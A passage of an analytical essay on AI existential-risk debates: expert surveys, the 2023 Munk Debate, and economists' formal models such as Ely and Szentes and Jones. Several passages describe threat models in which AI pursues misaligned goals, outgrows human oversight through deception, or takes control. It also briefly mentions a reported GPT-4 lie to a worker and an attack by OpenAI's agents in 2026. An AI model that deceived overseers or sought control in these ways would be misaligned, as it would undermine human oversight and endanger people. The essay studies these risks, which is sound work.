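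People who knew the term were less likely to think that others overstate the risks, and Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. People may also read about AI safety because they are already worried. About ten participants were safety researchers, most of them recruited through the fellowship that funded the study, and they alone could produce much of the correlation.

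Field also had participants read a short passage, in some cases from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", and found no clear change in their opinions. A short passage is a weak test, but LeCun's view is harder for Field's explanation to account for, because Russell put the argument to him directly and he still rejected it.

### Who counts as an expert

Each of these surveys used a different kind of expert. Etzioni chose senior figures. AI Impacts includes anyone with a recent paper at a leading venue, and its 2023 participants had worked in their area for a median of five years. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also included policy advisers, governance specialists and, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, two employees of an Australian bank.

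Those 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but they counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. One severe hurricane can cost that much, so their estimates are weak evidence about existential risk.

Employees of the leading AI companies know the newest systems best, but AI Impacts probably surveys too few of them because their employers now publish less. Some of them are more alarmed than the typical researcher. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving puts the chance of extinction at about 50% in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews with current and former employees.

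But the interviewers approached people through their own contacts, and they admit that the sample is not representative. Who is sampled can greatly affect the answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question as AI Impacts to an audience that had chosen to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard, and the median was about 50% before the talk began.

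Better experts would not solve the whole problem, because no one has observed a superintelligence and the argument for existential risk draws on several fields. AI researchers know most about whether current methods will keep improving and how often training produces the wrong goals. They have no special knowledge of whether governments would react in time or whether companies would hand over control of important systems. Forecasting is a separate skill, and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, have given lower estimates of the risk than AI specialists.

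The researchers' forecasts have been poor even on their own subject. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their 50% date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, so at least one of the two forecasts was far off. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of proving theorems worth publishing in top mathematics journals within 22 years. Within three years, the Los Angeles Times reported that people were already using AI to answer mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Such errors are a reason to distrust reassurance that relies on late dates, but they don't show that the researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe are too low.

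Experts' answers are more useful when the question concerns a single premise they know something about. In 2023, 82% of the researchers surveyed thought it likely or very likely that some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Of the eleven traits in the survey, the median researcher thought only one, taking actions to attain power, was less likely than not.

Grace and colleagues also gave respondents a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI system gives you exactly what you ask for, not what you want. Of those who read it, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Nobody could have inferred that judgment about priority from a forecast date or a p(doom).

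## Who must prove what: the 2023 Munk debate

AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and surveys can't settle which side has the burden of proof. Four researchers argued about this in Toronto on 22 June 2023, at a Munk Debate on the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat." Yoshua Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued against it with Melanie Mitchell.

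OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, three months before the debate. Tegmark and Elon Musk had since led a public call for a moratorium on training the largest models. The debate sold out Roy Thomson Hall, and 3M Health Information Systems' *AI talk* puts the audience at about 3,000. Each debater gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal. They then held about 40 minutes of open discussion before giving closing statements. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, used Bostrom's definition of existential risk.

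Griffiths had also interviewed each debater beforehand for The Hub, a Canadian news site, and the interviews show what each planned to argue.

### The case for the resolution

Tegmark opened by claiming that technology's "blast radius" keeps growing, from rocks to bombs to nuclear and biological weapons, according to *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, Video Highlight's summary of the recording. People can learn by trial and error when accidents are small, but he thought superhuman AI would be too powerful for that.

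He described three ways AI could wipe people out. A system might relentlessly pursue a goal that differs from ours and destroy us as a by-product, just as people have driven species extinct by cutting down rainforest for money. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible might order an obedient system to do it. Or people might hand over control voluntarily and end up no longer needed, because companies run by AI would outcompete those run by humans, and armies and governments would face the same pressure.

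Handing over control requires no rebellious machine and no murderer, so making every AI system perfectly obedient would not prevent it. But Tegmark said little about how losing control would lead to extinction, beyond telling Griffiths it was "pretty obvious" that this could end badly. Tim Scarfe and David Foster complained in MLST's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary* that he had given no credible mechanism for extinction. That is a fair criticism of his case for extinction, though Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers a permanent loss of control.

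Bengio argued that the brain is a biological machine, so people can probably build machines that match it, and that computers will also be able to share what they learn much faster than people can. He thought it almost certain that, once such machines are widely available, somebody malicious or misguided would give them instructions that could lead to a major catastrophe. He also repeated the argument from instrumental convergence that Russell had put to LeCun in 2019.

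He didn't claim that GPT-4 was dangerous by itself. He thought it lacked the ability to deliberate before answering, and that researchers might need a few years or several decades to add it. Recent progress had changed his mind about the danger, but he told Griffiths he would worry even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because governments had done "not much" about climate change in decades.

### Two cases against it

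LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem", like making turbojets safe. Nobody could have made turbojets safe in 1930, he said, and nobody has yet invented the design for human-level AI. He expected engineers to start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox with a way to switch them off, and improve them gradually. If engineers couldn't make such machines safe, he said, they would not build them. He cited nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which people considered in the 1950s and dropped because they were too dangerous.

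The turbojet comparison depends on the point Tegmark was disputing. Engineers made aircraft safer partly by studying crashes, and each crash killed a limited number of people. People could see the danger of nuclear cars in advance, and they already had petrol cars. It would be much harder for an AI company to give up a profitable system because of a danger its engineers can't demonstrate.

LeCun had a design he called objective-driven AI, with the hard-wired guardrails he still favors, but he had not built it. "So we don't know if it works," he told Griffiths. A little later he said that he had a solution and was therefore not worried.

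He answered the concern about malicious users by saying that good people are more numerous and better funded, so they will have more powerful AI. Social networks, for example, already use AI to remove terrorist propaganda. But a defense against engineered pandemics fails if it misses even one, whereas a social network can miss one post in a hundred and still do fairly well.

Mitchell argued that nobody had any evidence for the frightening scenarios. She described current systems as tools with no desires or agency, and objected to the way journalists wrote about them. The New York Times had reported that GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and lied to him about why. She looked into the story and found that a human had suggested using the worker and had typed everything in for the model, which couldn't even access the web. Her correction was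 useful in 2023, but it is less reassuring now that companies run agents that can access the web and use tools by themselves.

On stage she recalled that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had made similar predictions about superintelligence and been wrong. Tegmark countered that experts had recently erred in the opposite direction, when most thought machines were decades away from mastering language. Errors in both directions are a reason to distrust confident predictions about timing, including "not in the foreseeable future".

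Mitchell considered malicious use the only plausible route to catastrophe, but she thought society's many layers of institutions and technology would protect it. She argued that terrorists can already find information about weapons online and would still need a series of highly improbable events to succeed. Her argument is reasonable for people using tools like those of 2023, but it applies less to people whose tools can plan an attack better than defenders can plan against it.

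LeCun and Mitchell argued the same side, but their main premises contradicted each other. LeCun expected people to build superhuman machines, and his own research aimed at human-level AI. Mitchell thought nobody would build anything of the kind in the foreseeable future. His research could succeed in that time only if her main reason for calm was wrong. One debater compared the situation to a boat that may be heading for a waterfall. In that comparison, Bengio warned of the waterfall, Mitchell questioned whether it existed, and LeCun's position amounted to working out what to do when the boat got closer.

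The resolution's two opponents can consistently argue this way, because the resolution is false if either of them is right. But a listener then has to estimate the chance that both are wrong. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that Mitchell is right and nobody builds such machines this century. If someone does build them, she thinks there is an 80% chance that LeCun is right and they are safe. She is left with a 10% risk of catastrophe, even though she finds both opponents fairly convincing.

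### What "poses a threat" means

Tegmark said his side was "just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", while LeCun called it "negligible". The essay *Munk Debate on AI* quotes both remarks and concludes that, taken literally, the debate wasn't really about the resolution. A risk can be above zero and still negligible. The word "poses" doesn't specify how large or near the threat has to be, so which side needs evidence depends on how the word is read.

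| What the resolution could mean | Who needs evidence | What the debaters said |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe is possible | The opponents, who must rule it out | LeCun accepted that nobody can disprove the scenarios |
| A catastrophe is probable enough to act on | The supporters, but also anyone who calls the risk negligible | Tegmark and Bengio described mechanisms; LeCun compared the risk to an asteroid |
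| A catastrophe is imminent | The supporters | Bengio did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself |

Which side the exchange about asteroids supports depends on how the resolution is read. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), Karl von Wendt, who sides with Bengio and Tegmark, recalls that LeCun likened the risk from AI to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Tegmark put the asteroid risk at 1 in 100 million. If the resolution means only that the risk from AI is above zero, LeCun conceded it by making the comparison. If it means that the risk is large enough to act on, Tegmark's "not zero percent" doesn't establish it, because the asteroid risk is also above zero.

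LeCun's comparison also needs evidence. Tegmark's figure is roughly the yearly chance of an impact like the one that killed off the dinosaurs, or about one in a million over a century. Astronomers can estimate that chance from craters and the objects they track, whereas LeCun relied on analogies and an untested design. Someone who was 99% sure that Mitchell's argument was right, and 99% sure that LeCun's would hold if hers failed, would still be left with a risk of one in 10,000. To reach one in a million, they would have to be 99.9% sure of each.

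Each side tried to put the burden of proof on the other. Tegmark asked his opponents for extraordinary evidence that AI is not a threat, and a commenter on von Wendt's essay complained that this reversed the burden. The debaters also brought up a version of Bertrand Russell's teapot, his example of a claim that nobody can disprove and nobody should believe. Bengio answered that there is no evidence of a teapot flying between Jupiter and Saturn, but plenty that AI systems are becoming more intelligent. His answer works for premise 1, but growing AI ability doesn't show that AI systems will have bad goals or that people will fail to correct them.

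It is better to put the burden of proof on anyone who makes a confident estimate, high or low. Lack of evidence for a catastrophe is a reason to be uncertain, and one in a million is a very confident estimate. But uncertainty doesn't justify an estimate of 10% either. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, says in a comment on his essay *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes* that the real disagreement is whether the chance is more like 10% or "1-in-a-gazillion", a question the debaters spent little time on.

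Tegmark made a more useful proposal about a different burden of proof. He wanted developers of powerful AI to show regulators that it is safe before selling it, as drug companies must do with medicines. The drug rule determines who has to do the testing, and who bears the losses from delay, while nobody knows whether a drug is safe. It doesn't depend on the drug probably being harmful, so one can support the same rule for AI without agreeing that a catastrophe is likely.

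It is hard to know what would count as proof. A drug trial exposes a limited number of volunteers, but the effects of testing a superhuman system might not stay contained. LeCun's remark about turbojets in 1930 also applies, because nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist. Tegmark has since asked for more, arguing in Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025) for a ban on superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and keep it under control.

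### How the two sides talked past each other

Byrnes lists five ways the debaters failed to address each other's arguments. He says he favored the resolution, but he criticizes both sides.

LeCun counted future safety work as a reason to say there is no threat, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that they would do the work. Byrnes compares this to fires in cities. An outside observer can say that fires rarely spread through a city, but the fire chief has to treat them as a serious danger because the fire department is part of the reason they rarely spread. Bengio told LeCun on stage that proposing solutions meant admitting there was a problem to fix. Byrnes thought this difference over future safety work caused only a little of the confusion, but it affects the burden of proof. If the risk is low only because people will work hard on it, LeCun has to show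 that they will and that the work will succeed.

The debaters also kept changing the subject to when superhuman AI might arrive and whether language models could become dangerous, though the resolution mentions neither. Byrnes points out that nobody would hesitate to call a giant meteor an existential threat if astronomers found that it would hit Earth in 2123. He complains that Bengio came close to conceding that the worry depends on superhuman AI arriving within 20 years. Bengio was clearer in his interview with Griffiths, where he said that work should start now whether the machines are three years away or thirty.

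Von Wendt made a related mistake when he first summarized the debate, giving 10% to 50% as Bengio's estimate of existential risk. Bengio corrected him in a comment. The range was for the chance of superhuman AI, and it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

Byrnes's third complaint is about what he calls vibes. He thinks both sides made real arguments, but in ways that also told listeners what kind of person holds each view. Someone who hears "science fiction" or "denialism" learns whom to respect before hearing whether the claim is true. Byrnes thinks this works well for winning a debate but is a poor way to find the truth.

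All four debaters also shifted from discussing how large the risk is to what governments should do about it. These are separate questions, since one can think alcoholism is a serious problem without wanting to bring back Prohibition. Byrnes considers the risk from AI very large but was weakly against the proposed ban on large training runs. The essay *Munk Debate on AI* suggests that the organizers should have chosen a resolution about policy, such as whether to slow down research or publish the most advanced models openly.

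Finally, Mitchell said in both her opening and closing statements that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms such as misinformation and bias. Even if it does, Byrnes is right that this can't support her side of the resolution. If AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years, paying attention to that would not be a mere distraction. So her argument depends on the risk being very small, which is what she had to show.

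Byrnes thinks he and LeCun disagree mainly about whether LeCun's design would work. He expects it to produce machines that pursue their own interests with no regard for people. If he is right, LeCun's answer about malicious users also fails, because good people can't defend themselves with powerful, obedient AI if nobody knows how to make it. Whether the design would work is a technical question that researchers can work on, but a debate before 3,000 people was a poor place to examine it.

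### The vote

Before the debate, 67% of the audience voted for the resolution and 33% against. When Griffiths asked whether they might change their minds, 92% said yes, which he called extraordinary.

The voting system failed at the end of the debate. Griffiths tried a show of hands, called the result a draw for the time being, and said ticket buyers would receive a ballot by email within 24 hours. Von Wendt reports that the end of the video shows 61% for and 39% against. The organizers later published a final tally of 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, though most voters still supported the resolution.

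The organizers did not say how many people returned the ballot. If 500 randomly chosen audience members had returned it, chance alone could easily have moved the result by up to about four points in either direction. The bigger problem is that people decide for themselves whether to answer an email. Suppose nobody changed their mind, and 40% of the resolution's supporters voted again, compared with 46% of its opponents. The result would still have gone from 67–33 to 64–36.

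Munk Debates also announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. This confuses the net change with the share of people who changed. If 20% of the audience had switched from for to against and 17% the other way, the net change would also be three points, but 37% would have changed sides.

Von Wendt suggested that Mitchell's flat dismissal had made LeCun look moderate by comparison, and so won over undecided listeners. Von Wendt admitted he was speculating. The swing was also so small that there may be nothing to explain.

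### LeCun's bet on language models

Most claims in the debate are hard to check, but LeCun made a prediction with a deadline. "My bet is that within five years, those autoregressive LLMs will disappear," he told Griffiths. An autoregressive large language model (LLM) produces text by predicting each piece from those before it. LeCun expected more controllable systems to replace such models, perhaps ones that can reason and plan. He made a similar prediction on stage, and a commenter on von Wendt's essay who mostly agreed with him called it audacious.

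The five years end in June 2028. As of October 2026, the leading AI systems are still language models, and companies use them for far more than they did in 2023. To get reasoning and planning, developers have mostly trained these models to work through a problem in writing before answering and connected them to tools, rather than replacing them. LeCun could still be right if everyone abandoned language models in the next 20 months, but nothing suggests that they will.

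His opponents' dates should be checked too. Tegmark told Griffiths that many people expected superhuman intelligence within two years, or even one, but it had not arrived by June 2025. Bengio's range of a few years to a few decades is too wide to judge yet.

In September 2026, the French technology magazine Alliancy reported that LeCun still did not consider language models a viable path to human-level intelligence. That claim is different from his bet, and it could be right even though companies have kept using the models. He also said in 2023 that such models are "intrinsically unsafe", and the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026 is some evidence for that.

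LeCun told Griffiths that if scaling up language models did lead to human-level intelligence, the resulting systems would be intrinsically unsafe. He was calm because he expected engineers to switch to something like his own design before then. So far companies have kept scaling language models and made them much more capable, and the failure of his bet is more worrying because he considers that method unsafe.

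## Whether the danger must be put in a formal model: economists' debates since 2023

The Munk debaters spent little time on how probable a catastrophe is. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who co-founded the blog *Marginal Revolution*, thought nobody could know the probability and that anyone who claimed to know it should publish a formal model. Bloggers and AI researchers replied to him, and economists have since built several models, though none is quite what he asked for.

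### Cowen's challenge

Cowen argued in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (March 2023) that nobody could foresee the long-run effects of AI, just as nobody who saw the first printing presses foresaw what they would lead to. He recommended "radical agnosticism", by which he meant treating every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He also thought that talking about the future makes people pessimistic, because destruction is easy to describe and it is hard to see how a complicated world will hold together.

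He did not think Americans could keep things as they were, because the stability they were used to was ending anyway and China might build the technology first. So he wanted to "take the plunge", though he supported alignment research and had funded some himself.

In April 2023, Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* that he had asked GPT-4 and a number of well-informed people for a refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk is high, and nobody could name one. If the chance of catastrophe were even 30%, he wrote, someone should be able to model how it would happen. He admitted that the absence of a paper did not make the claims wrong.

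He also challenged Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who had argued that natural selection favors AI systems over humans and put the chance of doom above 80%. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) suggested that Hendrycks model how people will copy the AI systems that please them, at least at first, and how they can give AI systems incentives, as employers do with workers.

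On the podcast *EconTalk* in May, Cowen said he had asked for an "actual mathematical model of this process of how the world is supposed to end". *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes him comparing AI risk with COVID and climate change, for which researchers have models that they test against data. According to the episode description that Cowen (2023) posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he also thought people worried about AI were too willing to give up freedom and empower the state.

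Cowen's agnosticism is hard to reconcile with his demand for a model. If nobody can foresee what AI will do, publishing a model won't change that. One commenter on the challenge dismissed any such model as "pretense of knowledge", a phrase from the economist Friedrich Hayek, whose ideas Cowen had himself invoked against predictions of doom. Cowen could answer that he only wants a model from people who are confident. That would be a fair demand to make of Hendrycks, but less fair to make of someone who puts the risk at 5% and is very unsure of that estimate.

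### Whether uncertainty is reassuring

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accused Cowen of arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander gave the example of astronomers seeing a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but that would be no reason to relax. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might do, only one of which is killing everyone. That would not make the risk 1%, because the possibilities are not equally likely.

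Estimating the risk from history also requires an argument about which past events AI resembles. None of the hundred or so major inventions since farming has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander claims that about a dozen times a more intelligent species has arisen from one of our ancestors and wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%.

Alexander's objection is sound, but he then says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. This rule has the same problem as the list of aliens' plans, since "AI will kill everyone", "AI will rule over the survivors" and "people will stay in charge" can't all have a 50% chance. He gave his own estimate as 33% but did not derive it in this essay.

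The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz denied that extinction is one narrow scenario among many. He argued that machines that have goals, can copy themselves, and are faster and more intelligent than people would take control of the future by default. In his view, most of what they might do with it would leave no place for us, so survival requires specific things to go right. He compared this to predicting, after the discovery of fire, that humans would dominate the Earth. This is a good answer to Cowen, because a prediction that covers many scenarios can be likely even if each of them is unlikely. But Mowshowitz has to assume that the machines' goals will be bad for us. He supported that assumption partly by noting that most possible arrangements of matter have no value. Engineers don't pick arrangements at random, though, a point Thorstad made about reward functions.

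Cowen complained that these replies did not reason from history or deal with China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had earlier written on economic growth and existential risk, tried to do both in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*. He agreed that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons, noting that stray geese had nearly set off American early-warning systems during the Cold War. He argued that people can want reliable control over missiles without predicting exactly how an accident would happen, and that nobody yet knew how to control superhuman AI reliably. He put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 5% within 20 years. He wanted a large research effort and independent testing of new models, but opposed an immediate pause.

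Aschenbrenner also pointed out that Cowen had wrongly dismissed forecasts of AI progress a year earlier, while many people who had forecast it correctly were worried about controlling AI. This is good evidence against the claim that nobody can predict anything about AI, but it is much easier to predict that larger models will be more capable than to predict whether people will keep control of machines that nobody has built.

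### Attempts to supply a model

Economists already had models of very rapid growth, such as Hanson's growth modes, but these end in a richer economy, not a catastrophe. A commenter on Cowen's challenge wrote a small simulation of the danger itself. In it, AI systems become better aligned at first, then rapidly less aligned once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. He sent it to Cowen and says they agreed it was cool but not evidence. That seems right, because such a simulation only shows what follows from its author's assumptions.

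Another commenter suggested Carlsmith's six-premise argument. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) turned it into a computer model that represents uncertainty about each step with probability distributions.

This kind of model can't settle how likely a catastrophe is, because its inputs are the probabilities in dispute, but it can reveal mistakes in how people combine them. Suppose a woman thinks two theories of AI are equally likely. Under the pessimistic theory, each of five steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and under the optimistic one each has a 10% chance. If she averages the two theories at each step, she gets 50%, and multiplying across all five steps gives about 3%. But the pessimistic theory implies a 59% risk and the optimistic theory almost none, so her overall risk estimate should be about 30%. She overlooked that each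 step, if it happens, makes the pessimistic theory more likely.

In October 2023 Cowen welcomed a paper by two economists that came closer to what he wanted. "We finally have a model of some of these claims", he wrote in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). The paper, Ely and Szentes's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024, January version), describes an economy in which machines produce both consumer goods and more machines. Software determines how each machine divides its output, and new machines inherit the software with occasional small errors. Machines that make too many new machines spread faster than the others unless the market stops them.

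If buyers can see exactly what a machine's software does, they pay less for a machine whose software has an error, firms use it less, and it dies out. Ely and Szentes prove that this result does not hold if buyers see only a noisy signal of the software's behavior, however accurate the signal is, because as an error gets smaller, buyers' ability to detect it falls much faster than the advantage it gives the machine.

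For example, suppose that diverting an extra share ε of output to new machines raises a machine's growth rate by ε, and that lower prices reduce it by 100ε². The loss is then ten times the gain for an error of 10%, but only a tenth of the gain for an error of 0.1%, so the smaller error spreads and further errors can build on it. Better monitoring only reduces the size of the errors that get through. The only stable outcome is that machines make only machines and humans consume nothing.

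Cowen suggested changing the model so that rising costs could stop the machines from multiplying, people could design better contracts for them, or the faulty machines could displace other machines instead of harming people. The model also has no government that could step in when consumption began to fall. But it shows exactly which assumption separates safety from disaster, which verbal arguments often fail to do. It describes how a catastrophe could happen but does not estimate how likely one is.

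### What interest rates imply

Another way to avoid arguing about probabilities is to ask what investors believe. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should be high if people expect transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. If they save less and borrow more, interest rates rise. In a standard model:

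r = ρ + γg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in consumption, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1 and both ρ and g are 1%, the interest rate is 2% when nobody expects extinction. A 20% chance of extinction within ten years is about 2.2% a year, which would raise the rate to 4.2%. Expected growth of 10% a year, with no risk of extinction, would raise it to 11%.

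Long-term real interest rates in the United States were below 2% at the start of 2023, so Chow and his colleagues concluded that markets expected neither rapid growth nor doom in the coming decades. Either expectation would raise rates, so one can test whether investors believe AI will transform the world without knowing whether they expect it to go well.

But investors may not have thought about existential risk, and they have little incentive to correct market prices that ignore it. A trader who bets on higher interest rates makes money only if other people come to share her fears before the world ends. She could also borrow and spend now, but lenders limit how much she can borrow. The incentive to bet on rapid growth is stronger, because she would be alive to use her profits. Aschenbrenner said that many people who foresaw AI progress did bet on it by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia,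 though they were betting on AI's success, not on catastrophe.

Moderate risks would also move interest rates too little to detect. Aschenbrenner's 5% risk over 20 years would raise rates by only about a quarter of a percentage point, which nobody could separate from the effects of government borrowing or central bank policy. The argument therefore counts against the view that investors expect dramatic change soon, but it gives almost no evidence about whether a risk like his is real.

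### Growth against extinction

Suppose AI brings both rapid growth and some risk of extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much of that risk would be worth accepting. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, measures people's well-being with a utility function:

u(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), if γ > 1

Here c is consumption per person, with today's American average set to 1. Death has a utility of 0, and the constant ū determines how much better life is than death. The number γ is now also a measure of risk aversion. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), utility rises without limit as consumption grows, but when γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū.

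Society uses the AI for T years. Consumption grows at a rate g and there is a yearly extinction risk of δ, so consumption reaches e^(gT) and the chance of survival is e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones lets all of this happen at once, after which the survivors' consumption stays constant. Expected welfare is then proportional to:

e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT))

One more year of AI reduces expected welfare by a fraction δ because everyone might die. It also raises welfare by a fraction g × c × u′(c)/u(c), where u′(c) is the utility of a little more consumption. Society should stop when the two are equal, which gives:

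u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left. That is about six times average yearly consumption of $40,000, so the left side is about 6 today. Jones supposes that AI brings 10% growth a year. If the yearly extinction risk is 1%, then g/δ is 10, and society should use the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

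With log utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + log c, where c is consumption relative to its starting level. This value reaches 10 when log c is 4, which means consumption has risen about 55-fold. That takes 40 years and carries a 33% risk of extinction. When γ is 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 after consumption has risen by only 57%.

| Risk aversion γ | Best time to use the AI | Rise in consumption | Extinction risk accepted | Most risk worth taking once for unlimited consumption |
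|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% | Anything below 100% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% | 8% |

The last column follows from the same utility functions. Today's utility is 6 in each case, and when γ is 2, utility can't exceed 7. A gamble on unlimited consumption is then worth taking only if the chance of survival is at least 6/7, so even an economic singularity would not justify a one-in-six risk.

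If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the average American should not use the AI at all, whatever the value of γ in the table. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", yet the answer can depend entirely on which one is right. People who agree about the danger could also disagree about whether to proceed because their incomes differ. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, so they would accept the 2% risk that the average American refuses.

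The size of the population has no effect, because everyone shares in both the growth and the risk, so Bostrom's enormous number of future lives would not by itself change the answer. Longer lives would change it, because extra years lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. A woman with 40 years left would accept up to a 50% risk of death to have 80 instead, if she counted only her own years and valued them equally. Jones finds that cures for disease could make large existential risks worth taking.

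The simple model in Jones's *The AI Dilemma*, which a refereed journal published in 2024, takes the extinction risk as given and does not explain how AI would kill anyone, so it is not the model of "how the world is supposed to end" that Cowen requested. It also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. An online extension, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, considered pauses, and its author announced in August 2025 that a coding error had hidden cases in which a pause was best. Formal modeling makes such mistakes easier to find, though it does not prevent them.

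### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. He starts from COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

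The best amount to spend also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's entire GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even if it places no value on future generations. If the risk is 0.5%, it should spend 8.3%. When Jones varied the assumptions at random, the best amount averaged more than 8% of GDP, and spending at least 1% was worthwhile in most cases.

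With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the best amount to spend on safety falls to zero once the ten-year risk is as low as about 0.24%. Someone who agrees with LeCun that AI is about as dangerous as an asteroid could therefore accept the whole model and still spend nothing. No one has measured how much safety a given amount of money buys, and Jones said in an interview for Stanford (Gilson 2026) that he could not give the exact right number.

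The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a similar conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They calculate that even at a 1% risk, a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. They present 1% as consistent with LeCun's low estimates, but it is far above the asteroid risk he mentioned at the Munk Debate. Their figure is also the most the planner would give up for complete safety, which no one is offering. They make a strong case for spending more than the tiny share of GDP that now goes to AI safety, if there is useful research to fund.

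Cowen has continued to expect large economic effects from AI without accepting the argument that it will cause human extinction. According to the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, he and hundreds of economists, AI researchers and technology figures signed a statement warning that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and bring both great wealth and large-scale job losses. But in an interview with the magazine *The Point*, quoted in Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he said he had "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world".

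## Motives, conflicts of interest and attention: feuds among executives and deep-learning pioneers

While the economists argued mostly about models and evidence, technology executives and, later, deep-learning pioneers have argued at least as much about one another's motives.

People who dismiss warnings about AI often make three charges together. The first is that the speaker profits from the claim, since a technology that could end the world sounds worth investing in. The second is regulatory capture, in which companies use the claim to get rules that suit the leading firms and keep competitors out. The third, the distraction argument, is that talk of existential risk draws attention and resources away from present harms such as bias and misinformation.

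| Charge | What follows if it is true |
|---|---|
| The speaker profits | The warning is weaker evidence of danger |
| The claim serves to capture regulation | The rules the speaker proposes need close scrutiny |
| The claim distracts from present harms | Talking about the risk has a cost, even if the risk is real |

None of this bears directly on whether the risk is real. Suppose a woman puts the chance that AI is dangerous at 10%, and then hears an executive warn about it. If executives would give this warning 80% of the time when AI is dangerous and 20% of the time when it is safe, her estimate should rise to 31%. If they would give it 80% of the time in both cases, because it attracts investors, her estimate should stay at 10%. It should fall below 10% only if she thinks executives warn more often when AI is safe than when it is dangerous.

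### Musk, Page and Zuckerberg

Elon Musk began warning the public about AI in 2014, when he had invested in AI start-ups but did not yet run an AI laboratory. In August he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he said at MIT that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", and suggested regulatory oversight.

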